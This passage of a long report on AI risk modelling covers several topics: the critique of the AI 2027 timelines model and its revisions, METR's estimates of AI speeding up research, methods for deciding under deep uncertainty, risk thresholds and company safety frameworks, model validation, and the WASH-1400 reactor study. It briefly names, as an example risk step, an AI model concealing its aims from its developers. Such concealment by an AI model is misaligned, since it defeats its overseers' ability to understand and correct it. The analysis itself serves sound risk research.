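| 40 | about 137 million years | 180 months | 44 months |

The superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon at 45 months, so it produces a superhuman coder within that time however many doublings one needs. The starting point hardly matters either, since the curve would still reach 256 hours in under 45 months if it started from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The critic found this by writing the team's verbal description as an equation and trying extreme values, which requires only school algebra and a habit of testing formulas at their limits.

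The AI 2027 team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. With that correction, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, which answers the nanosecond example. But the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on only two numbers, the first doubling time and the 10 per cent reduction. It would come after 90 months with a 5 per cent reduction and after 30 months with a 15 per cent reduction, yet the original model used exactly 10 per cent in every run.

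The team also defended superexponential growth. It argued that an AI better than humans at every task would have an infinite horizon, which only faster-than-exponential growth could reach in a finite time. It added that long tasks share skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from one month to two may be easier than extending it from one day to two. The critic thought the opposite was likely for language models, because they have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

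METR's 11 data points could not show which curve was right. The critic fitted two three-parameter curves to them, and both fitted closely, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The team liked this demonstration and agreed that many curves fit the past. METR's latest figures don't show which of the team's two curves is right either. By November 2026 the doubling time should have been about 2.5 months on the superexponential curve and 4.5 months on the exponential one, and METR's estimate of 3.6 months lies between them.

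Another criticism came from "backcasting", or running a model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. The model implied that AI research was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was between 3 and 30 per cent. The cause was an error in how the program filled in values between two estimates. The team put the speed of research at 1.1 times normal in 2025 and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between, the program used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Correcting the error, which a backcast before publication would have revealed, moved the median date back by nine months.

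The critic also compared the written description with the code. The description showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, with an 80 per cent range for the date of mastery from early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The critic first said the description omitted these ranges, then withdrew the claim because a table in the description listed them. The team said it had adjusted the fitted result by judgement and should have made this clearer. Finding the discrepancy required reading someone else's code and tracing each number to its source.

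Some of the smaller criticisms are in the table below.

| Criticism | The team's answer | Skill involved |
|---|---|---|
| The starting horizon was exactly 15 minutes in every run | Allowing for uncertainty was plausible but would make little difference | Quantifying uncertainty |
| The team guessed the highest possible RE-Bench score, and tried only guesses high enough for AI to reach the target | The guess was reasonable, and the description now states the range | Sensitivity analysis |
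| A widely shared graph did not come from the model, and made each doubling 15 per cent faster instead of 10 | Agreed, and found another error in the graph, but said that it had understated their case | Reproducing published results |
| There were too many parameters for so few data points | Leaving factors out would only mean adjusting for them by intuition | Choosing between simple and complex models |

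The team paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. The resulting changes, along with another reviewer's corrections and some of the team's own, moved Lifland's median date from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The team still disagreed that the model was bad, and said it should have given superexponential growth more weight. The team had a reasonable case for including such a curve, since a purely exponential model also makes a strong assumption. But the critic was right that the forecast depended heavily on a number with little supporting evidence and no uncertainty range.

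### How the forecasts changed

In December 2025 the team released a new model, the AI Futures Model, in which progress depends on "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It leaves out RE-Bench and lets users explore individual runs online. The median reduction in difficulty from one doubling to the next is now 8 per cent. A METR researcher has published a simplified version (METR, 2026).

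*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut two inputs, the estimated doubling time (from 5.5 months to four) and the required horizon (from three years to one). The cut to the required horizon was based on a judgement about how impressive one new model was. On an exponential curve with a four-month doubling time, that cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

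By August the team was looking for alternatives to the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to use how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from this speed-up and extrapolate how long the remainder takes to double. With each doubling, a speed-up of 1.5 times would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

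The largest revision came in November. In a report on Anthropic, METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The AI 2027 team took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concede that even their most aggressive forecast from August put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

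One of their methods keeps only the simulation runs that match the new observation. This is a legitimate way to update a model, and it gives a median of February 2027. But if fewer than 4 per cent of runs match, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 remain, and they come from the edge of the distribution, where the modeller has usually thought least about the inputs. The observation is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. When the team also required runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast moved later. The team's simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

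In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 per cent of the pace the original scenario predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. But the team estimated in November that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can be too fast on one quantity and too slow on another, which a single grade would not show.

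### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether this acceleration continues depends on a feedback loop, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

In an invented example, a 1 per cent increase in AI capability raises research labour by 1.5 per cent. Each 1 per cent of extra labour raises total effort by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra effort raises capability by 1.2 per cent. Multiplying 1.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 gives 0.9, so an initial improvement of 1 per cent leads to another 0.9 per cent, then 0.81, and so on, adding up to about 10 per cent. If each 1 per cent of extra labour raised effort by 0.6 per cent instead, the product would be 1.08, and each improvement would be larger than the last.

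A small change in one stage can therefore decide whether progress fades or accelerates. The middle stage is the most disputed, because researchers need chips to run experiments, and extra labour helps little if all the chips are already in use. Davidson thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later.

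GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, models a similar loop for the whole economy. It has three linked parts. The first estimates how much effective compute results from spending on chips and research, and the second estimates the share of work tasks that AI can do with that compute. The third is a model of economic growth, in which automation raises output and investors reinvest part of that output in AI.

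Building the model required knowledge of how AI improves with computing power, of growth economics to represent saving and production, and of numerical optimisation. The optimisation is difficult because investors in the model look ahead. How much they spend this year depends on returns decades later, which depend on everyone's spending in between, so the program has to solve for all years together.

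The tasks left to humans also limit how quickly automation can raise output. Suppose a job consists of ten necessary tasks that each take an hour. If AI does nine of them almost instantly, a worker produces nearly ten times as much, and making the AI a thousand times faster adds almost nothing. Output can rise much further only if AI takes over the last task or the worker does it more quickly. A model that added AI labour to human labour would leave out this limit.

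GATE has a similar curve problem, because nobody has data on how much effective compute would automate most of the economy. Its basic version also assumes that investors have perfect foresight, so it leaves out panic and surprise. GATE calculates output and investment but not harm, so a risk modeller could use it to estimate how quickly AI use will spread, but would need a separate model of what could go wrong.

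### Deciding without agreed probabilities

The critic of AI 2027 concluded that people should not base important decisions on models like this and should instead look for plans that work however AI develops. The team replied that the alternative to a model is intuition, and that even people who refuse to forecast do so implicitly when they decide, for example, whether to start law school. The two sides disagreed about the model's structure as well as its inputs. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or which consequences matter most.

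Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a set of methods for such cases. One proposal for using it in AI governance starts with an agent-based model of governments, AI companies, campaign groups and users. The analyst then works through these steps:

1. List the uncertain inputs, and give each a range but no probabilities.
2. List the available policies, such as transparency rules or funding for safety research, and the outcomes that people care about.
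3. Run the model for thousands of combinations of inputs, and find the conditions that lead to the worst outcomes.
4. Search for policies that do well under those conditions.
5. Test the surviving policies on tens of thousands of other futures, and keep those that do acceptably in most of them.

The search keeps the outcomes separate instead of combining them into one score. It discards a policy only if another is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Several policies usually remain, so this only postpones the argument about how to weigh privacy against safety until someone has to choose between them.

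The proposal is only a sketch, with no finished model or results, and its author admits that the variables are still abstract. But a small invented example can show how the method works and where it has problems.

A regulator wants safety rules in force before AI models reach a time horizon of 167 hours. Thorough rules take 12 months to prepare and carry a loss of 1 unit. Emergency rules take 6 months and carry a loss of 3 because they are cruder. If the rules come too late, the harm adds a further loss of 20. The horizon is now 27 hours, so the thorough rules will be too late if its doubling time is under 4.6 months, and the emergency rules will be too late if it is under 2.3 months.

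| Doubling time | Cost of thorough rules | Cost of emergency rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 21 | 23 |
| 3.6 months | 21 | 3 |
| 7 months | 1 | 3 |

The proposal recommends minimising regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the best policy in a given future. The thorough rules have a maximum regret of 18, in the middle row, while the regret of the emergency rules is never above 2. The emergency rules are the better choice on this test, which doesn't require the regulator to estimate how likely each future is.

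### Do the probabilities come back?

The regulator has still judged likelihood by deciding which futures to include, because leaving a future out has the same effect on the decision as giving it a probability of zero. For example, if the table left out every doubling time below five months, the thorough rules would come out best because they would never be late.

The results also depend on how the analyst samples the futures. Suppose everyone agrees that the doubling time is between two and 12 months. If the analyst spreads the futures evenly over that range, the thorough rules are late in 26 per cent of them. If the analyst instead spreads them evenly over the equivalent range of one to six doublings a year, the thorough rules are late in 67 per cent. Neither choice is neutral, so saying that a rule "works in most futures" is a claim about probability, even if the analyst doesn't describe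 it as one.

Choosing the policy with the least bad worst case does not avoid the problem. In the table, the thorough rules have the better worst case, 21 against 23, but only because of the two-month row, in which both policies fail. Without that row, the emergency rules have the better worst case, 3 against 21. The AI 2027 team made a similar point about plans for "extreme uncertainty". The phrase could mean spreading the probability of advanced AI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years, or it could mean taking seriously the short forecasts of people at AI companies. These lead to very different plans.

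The method is still useful, mainly for finding out which disagreements matter. Its third step shows that the thorough rules fail when the doubling time is below 4.6 months, however the analyst draws the futures. With the costs above, the emergency rules are better on average if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the doubling time is between 2.3 and 4.6 months. The regulator therefore only has to judge whether that chance is above 10 per cent, not estimate a full probability distribution. METR's estimate of 3.6 months makes it hard to argue that the chance is lower. People can often agree on a question like this even when they disagree about the exact probability.

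Running thousands of futures through one model tests only the inputs, so it helps less when the model itself is wrong. To cover disagreement about the model's structure, the analyst has to include rival models, such as exponential, superexponential and logistic curves, and choosing which rivals to include is also a judgement.

The regulator could also adopt an adaptive plan, which specifies in advance the observations, or "signposts", that would trigger a change of policy. It might begin work on the thorough rules and switch to emergency rules if the measured doubling time fell below 4.6 months. This takes fewer resources than preparing for everything, but the regulator has to see the signpost early enough to act. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.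 A regulator that relied on published data could therefore miss such a signpost or see it too late.

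## Checking a model and using it in a decision

A risk model is relevant to a decision if a named person or body must choose between at least two options, and the model's result could change that choice and is available before they choose. An estimate of the total risk from AI this century rarely meets these conditions, because no single body decides how much of that risk to accept. The National Academies take a similar view of nuclear war. They suggest that decision-makers may get more from narrower questions, such as how likely a border detector is to notice a given level of radiation. A comparable question about AI is whether a company should offer an AI model's hacking abilities to everyone or only to vetted customers.

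The decision also affects what kind of model to build. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model for judging whether a risk exceeds a limit should be clearest around that limit, while a model for choosing between safeguards must accurately represent how each one reduces harm. Using one model for both purposes could distort the answers.

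### What a better estimate is worth

Suppose a company can release an AI model now or delay it to build a safeguard. Delay costs $10 million and prevents all harm. Without delay, there is an 80 per cent chance of $5 million in harm and a 20 per cent chance of $60 million.

| Choice | Cost if harm is low (80%) | Cost if harm is high (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $5 million | $60 million | $16 million |
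| Delay | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Learn the truth, then choose | $5 million | $10 million | $6 million |

Delay is better than immediate release. But if the company could first learn whether the harm would be high, it would delay only in that case, and its expected cost would fall from $10 million to $6 million. The value of this information is therefore $4 million, which is the most the company should pay for a perfect answer, including the cost of waiting for it. A study that held up the release at a cost of $5 million would not be worth doing.

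Real tests make mistakes. In this example, releasing is better only if the probability of high harm is below about 9 per cent. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of high-harm models and wrongly flags 20 per cent of low-harm ones. If the model passes, the probability of high harm falls from 20 to 3 per cent, and the company releases it. The test lowers the expected cost from $10 million to $7.8 million, so it is worth $2.2 million. If the test caught only 60 per cent of high-harm models, a pass would lower the probability only to 11 per cent. The company would then delay whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing to it, even though it improves the estimate.

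The answer also depends on whose costs count. If the company pays for the delay but bears only 30 per cent of the harm, immediate release costs it $4.8 million on average, and it will prefer that to a $10 million delay. A regulator who counts everyone's losses could use the same model and order the delay.

### Risk thresholds

Regulators who face many similar decisions can set a risk threshold in advance, which is a limit on how likely a given harm, or an event that leads to it, may be. For example, US and European guidance on certifying large airliners limits the probability of each possible failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. A design with 100 such possible failures could therefore have a total risk of about one in ten million per hour.

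The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of core damage, an accident that damages a reactor's fuel, to at most one in 10,000 per reactor per year. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, gives an objective of one in 100,000 per year for a large early release of radioactivity. Even if 100 reactors ran for 40 years exactly at the core damage limit, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one core damage accident.

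Core damage, much like a dangerous capability in AI, is a step on the way to harm. Nuclear engineers have models that connect core damage to deaths, but nobody has a comparably tested model that connects a hacking score to financial losses. EPRI reports a significant margin between the two objectives and the regulator's goals for public health. Even in the nuclear industry, these goals serve as general guides and not as rules for specific licensing decisions, according to a Commission policy paper, though in 1996 an advisory committee recommended deriving guidelines for individual plants from them.

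A threshold must also specify which part of an uncertain result it applies to. In the invoice-fraud simulation, the average loss with AI was $77 million, but the loss exceeded $100 million in about a quarter of the runs. This result would satisfy a rule that the average must be below $100 million, but would break one that allowed at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding that amount.

Thresholds are harder to apply when a model leaves out scenarios. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound above the threshold is enough to reject a system, but one below it doesn't show that the system is acceptable.

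### What AI companies say they will accept

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These definitions include no probability, so they don't distinguish a one in ten chance of disaster from a one in ten million chance.

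Other measurable limits were also rare. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative thresholds on risk indicators such as capabilities. OpenAI had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, defined as progress equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

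SaferAI, which did the assessment, favours quantitative risk management and helped write one of the 12 frameworks, so its scores are open to dispute. The finding about probabilities is easier to verify, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. It found that several had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. The institute advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. It urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework.

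The institute also noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. In such a company, even a good risk estimate may have no effect. The law adds only limited pressure. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but a company whose framework states no limit can hardly be fined for exceeding one.

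### Four checks

In a code review, someone other than the author reads the program and compares it with the written description. The reviewer also runs the program on inputs with known answers. In the invoice-fraud program, replacing every range with its best guess should give a loss of $31.5 million with AI, and using the same inputs with and without AI should give an uplift of exactly 1. These tests can find programming errors, but they can't show whether the model describes the world correctly.

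For that, the modeller can compare the model's results with past data, ideally by building the model from one part of the record and using it to predict the rest. Risk.net's *Cyber risk can be modelled like credit risk, says Richmond Fed* describes such a test by a team at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The team could identify firms that had cyber incidents about as well as credit scores identify bad borrowers. But a model could tell riskier firms from safer ones this well and still predict ten times too many incidents.

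Past data are harder to use for AI risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that incident records often don't show what AI contributed. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, attacks made without it will also become difficult to find, and modellers will lose their baseline.

Independent rebuilding means giving a second team the same question and raw data, but not the first team's model. Comparing the two teams' models can reveal choices that the first team made without noticing. Such choices can greatly affect the results. Risk.net's *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds* describes research by an analyst at ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, in which different statistical methods gave very different estimates of cyber losses from historical data.

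Jackson and colleagues therefore want several models of the same risk. Two teams might disagree about the expected damage but agree that one safeguard prevents more of it than another, which may be all the decision-maker needs to know. They also suggest averaging the models and giving more weight to those that predict better. Weather forecasters do this, but they can score their models every day, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if the teams consulted the same experts or overlooked the same scenario.

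The remaining check is to compare the model's predictions with incidents that happen after it is finished. For a catastrophe, this evidence would come too late. Jackson and colleagues propose testing parts of a model instead, for example with a randomised trial in which only some of the novices may use AI for a task. The modeller can then compare the results with the model's estimate for that task. Such trials must be large. If a model estimates that AI raises the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 50 in each group, the chance is about one in five.

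The table shows which of these checks two of the best-known published models have had.

| Check | SaferAI's nine cyber models | AI 2027 timelines model |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | No outside review reported | An outside critic found errors after publication |
| Comparison with past data | None reported for the total risk | The critic ran the model backwards, and it did not match the past |
| Independent rebuilding | None reported | A METR researcher published a simplified version of the later model, but not a fresh one |
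| Testing against later events | None reported | The team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 itself |

Experts reviewed SaferAI's baselines, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who see a finished model may shift their own estimates towards its numbers. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then reconcile them, which would take more work. The 12 months that SaferAI's models cover are ending, so it could now also compare some of its inputs with records from 2026.

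Even a well-tested model goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the modellers are in it. The team would then review the affected assumptions whenever a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack appears, without waiting for a fixed date.

The National Academies say that all models should be validated before use. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude every model of an AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues make the standard depend on the use, so a model might be good enough for deciding which safeguard to study first but not for certifying that a system is safe. This is more practical, but it works only if people don't later use the model for something more demanding.

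### WASH-1400 and false precision

A number that nobody can check may do harm by making a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "pseudo-quantification" in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Supporters of AI risk modelling often point to WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, whose figures also drew fierce criticism before its methods became standard.

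The study began under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, says that officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, directed the three-year, $3 million project. Their team used fault trees to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failures that could lead to one. The press release for the final report said that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of a fatal injury in a reactor accident.

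In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because it had poor data, used questionable statistics, and could not quantify single events that disable several components at once. The group also found that the team had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms, and that the executive summary gave readers too much confidence in the results.

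The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979), which had taken over as regulator, accepted these findings that January. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. They could distribute the study only with the review group's critique attached.

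Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had found that small losses of coolant and operator error contributed significantly to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the Commission's chairman described it as important for licensing reviews, new designs and inspection priorities.

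Three Mile Island supported the study's account of how a meltdown could begin, but a single accident is weak evidence of how often meltdowns will happen. The method's recovery was not inevitable, although the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that its success has made it look that way. People also continued to dispute the numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complained that plant risk assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience showed.

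The comparison with AI is weakest on data. If 1,000 similar valves run for ten years and 20 of them fail, the failure rate is about 0.2 per cent a year, and an engineer can use that figure for a new plant with the same kind of valve. There is no such record for a step like "the AI model conceals its aims from its developers". A record for one AI model may also be a poor guide to its successor a few months later. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths from current AI would be of little use for judging the future systems that people worry about. Misuse raises a further problem that valve failure does not, because criminals look for ways round a safeguard.

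Reactor data were also incomplete, especially on human error, and the 1979 instructions took this into account. Staff could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. By that standard, today's AI risk models can support some comparisons but not a reliable estimate of total risk. Models of familiar cyberattacks come closer to the standard than models of loss of control.

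Even a comparison can be wrong if the model leaves something out. Suppose a model estimates a risk of $100 million, and safeguard A would prevent half of it while safeguard B would prevent 30 per cent, so A looks better. If the model has missed another $100 million of harm that only B reduces, also by 30 per cent, then B prevents $60 million in total, compared with $50 million for A.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against a single published probability of an AI catastrophe, but much weaker against a cyber risk model that a company uses to compare two safeguards, as long as the company knows which scenarios the model leaves out.

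### Reporting a wide range

A minister may read only the summary, so the summary has to state the uncertainty too. The National Academies say that analysts must express probabilities in terms decision-makers understand, but warn that turning numbers into words can lose important detail. For example, "moderate risk" could mean a 5 per cent chance to one reader and a 40 per cent chance to another.

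Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that companies must phone a supplier before paying into a new bank account, and the modeller expects the rule to halve the chance that a fraudulent payment goes through. A summary based on the invoice-fraud simulation might read:

> The rule would roughly halve losses from AI-assisted invoice fraud. Without it, losses have a nine in ten chance of being between about $10 million and $220 million a year, with an average estimate of about $80 million. They have about a one in four chance of exceeding $100 million. The estimate depends most on how often fraudulent payments go through, which banks could help measure. It does not cover new kinds of fraud.

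The summary begins with the effect of the rule because the regulator has to decide on the rule. It gives the range next to the average and rounds both, since "$77.3 million" would suggest more accuracy than the model has. It also states what would improve the estimate and what the range leaves out.

The modeller should then explain whether the width of the range matters. If the rule costs $5 million a year, it is worth having even near the bottom of the range, where it would save about $5.5 million, so the regulator doesn't need a more precise estimate. If it costs $30 million, the average saving of about $38 million still justifies it, but in more than half of the simulation's runs the rule costs more than it saves. The regulator needs to know both facts before choosing, because the rule may well look like a waste of money afterwards even if it was the right decision.

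## How far AI safety researchers already have these skills

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well AI safety researchers can build, calculate or check a risk model. The available surveys mostly cover opinions and backgrounds. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the attitudes of more than 4,000 AI researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the demographics, personalities and views of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

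The closest thing to a knowledge test is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for which AI experts reported how familiar they were with certain AI safety ideas. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with them. But someone can be familiar with these ideas and still multiply the wrong probabilities when estimating risk.

A fairly easy direct test would be to give a random sample of researchers a chain of attack steps that counts one obstacle twice, and see how many notice. With 125 participants, the margin of error would be at most about 9 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a common skill from a rare one.

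Until someone does this, the evidence is indirect. It is stronger if it covers safety researchers themselves and records work they have done rather than jobs employers want to fill. Nothing published so far does both well.

### Who works in the field

According to a 2025 count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, with around 600 in technical research at 67 organisations and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work at 49. The count also implied that the technical workforce was growing by about 21 per cent a year. The headcounts were intuitive guesses for each organisation, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. A reader noticed that the estimates for past years had risen since the previous version, and suggested that the technical total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200.

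Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that 373 people, or 3.4 per cent of staff, work on safety at four leading AI companies. The estimate is very rough because it doesn't define a safety role. The companies also differ greatly, with reports putting OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three.

Newcomers may soon outnumber all these people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published evidence on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships this year. Not all of them will stay in the field, but a description of its skills in 2025 could quickly go out of date.

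Less is known about what these people studied. The researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* had all taken a scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. They were not a random sample, and all of them had succeeded in entering the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists eight groups of skills useful for policy work, one of which includes statistics and quantitative analysis. The list describes what policy jobs may require, and is little evidence of what the 500 non-technical workers can do.

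### What machine-learning training covers

Much technical safety research consists of experiments in machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from data. People who train for this work learn many of the skills needed to calculate a risk. Anyone who can train a neural network could write the invoice-fraud simulation in a few minutes.

They would also be used to scoring probabilities. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, and penalise it by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the word that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 2.3 for 10 per cent. As with the Brier score, forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe, and confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

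Some experimental habits also carry over to risk analysis. Machine-learning researchers often remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed, which resembles varying one input at a time in a sensitivity analysis. They also hold back some data for testing, as a risk modeller does when checking a model against past events.

Machine-learning researchers' training is less useful when there are no data. They usually have thousands of examples with known answers, and rarely need to collect estimates from specialists and work out which specialists misread the question. They do study calibration, but usually that of a program's predictions rather than their own or other people's.

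To compare safeguards, a modeller also needs to know what causes an event, which a program can predict without identifying. For example, big hospitals have larger security teams and report more attacks, so a program might learn to predict more attacks where security teams are large. Its predictions may be accurate, but a hospital would not make itself safer by dismissing its security team.

Rare events cause another difficulty. If one company in 1,000 suffers a catastrophic attack, a program that always predicts "no attack" is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Machine-learning researchers have ways of giving rare cases more weight, but these methods need at least some examples, and there are none of an AI catastrophe.

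Someone training a model normally tries to reduce a fixed measure of error. In decision analysis, an analyst starts with a choice and checks whether a smaller error would change it. A researcher who judges tests only by their accuracy may overlook this step.

These are inferences from what machine learning covers, which is only moderate evidence of what people who studied it know. For example, researchers who trained before neural networks came to dominate the field may know Bayesian networks well, because they were a standard topic then.

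### What employers advertise for

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 jobs in AI safety and security on its job board. Each job has one or more tags for the main skills it requires, so the shares below overlap.

| Tag | Jobs | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
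| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Data | 83 | 2.3% |
| Finance | 43 | 1.2% |

The job board has no tag for risk modelling, statistics or forecasting, so the 2.3 per cent figure for data doesn't measure the field's demand for quantitative specialists. A job building models of cyberattacks could be tagged as research, policy, information security or some combination of them. If one in ten of the research jobs (about 157) had involved risk modelling, the table would look the same as if none had.

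The figures are even less informative about how many people already have risk-modelling skills, and on that question they are the weakest evidence of all, despite the large sample. Epoch AI cautions in its own study of vacancies at AI companies that job postings show the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff. An organisation that isn't advertising for risk modellers may have enough of them, or may never have thought of hiring one. Many organisations also fill posts without advertising.

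### Statistics in AI benchmarks

Finished research is a better guide to researchers' skills. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Leaving out margins of error can make a chance difference look like a real one. Suppose one AI model solves 70 of 100 benchmark tasks and another solves 64. If each model had attempted its own random sample of tasks, the 6-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the second model could easily be better. With 1,000 tasks each, the margin would be about 4 points. A score of 50% on Cybench's 40 tasks has a margin of about 15 points. A modeller who estimates the chance of a successful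 attack from that score carries the error into the risk estimate.

These margins assume random sampling, which only 17.1 per cent of the papers used even in part. Another 12.3 per cent used only data that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so an AI model's score may not show how well the model handles larger ones, and the margin of error doesn't account for this.

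The papers were also often unclear about what they measured. About 78 per cent gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, a common problem for alignment benchmarks. A risk modeller who chooses a test score as an indicator has to know what the score represents.

The review's percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A missing error bar also doesn't prove that the authors couldn't calculate one, since conferences had accepted papers without error bars for years.

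The larger problem is that most of these authors were not safety researchers. Only 8.1 per cent of the benchmarks, or about 36, concerned alignment, so the overall rate of 16 per cent could hold whatever share of the alignment benchmarks used statistics. If none of the 36 had, the rate for the rest would be about 17 per cent, and if all 36 had, it would be about 9 per cent.

However, machine-learning authors may be becoming a better proxy for AI safety researchers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with only about 150 of 954 in 2026. Some links probably went unnoticed, but most of the growth has come from people outside the dedicated organisations, who probably have the same statistical habits as other machine-learning researchers.

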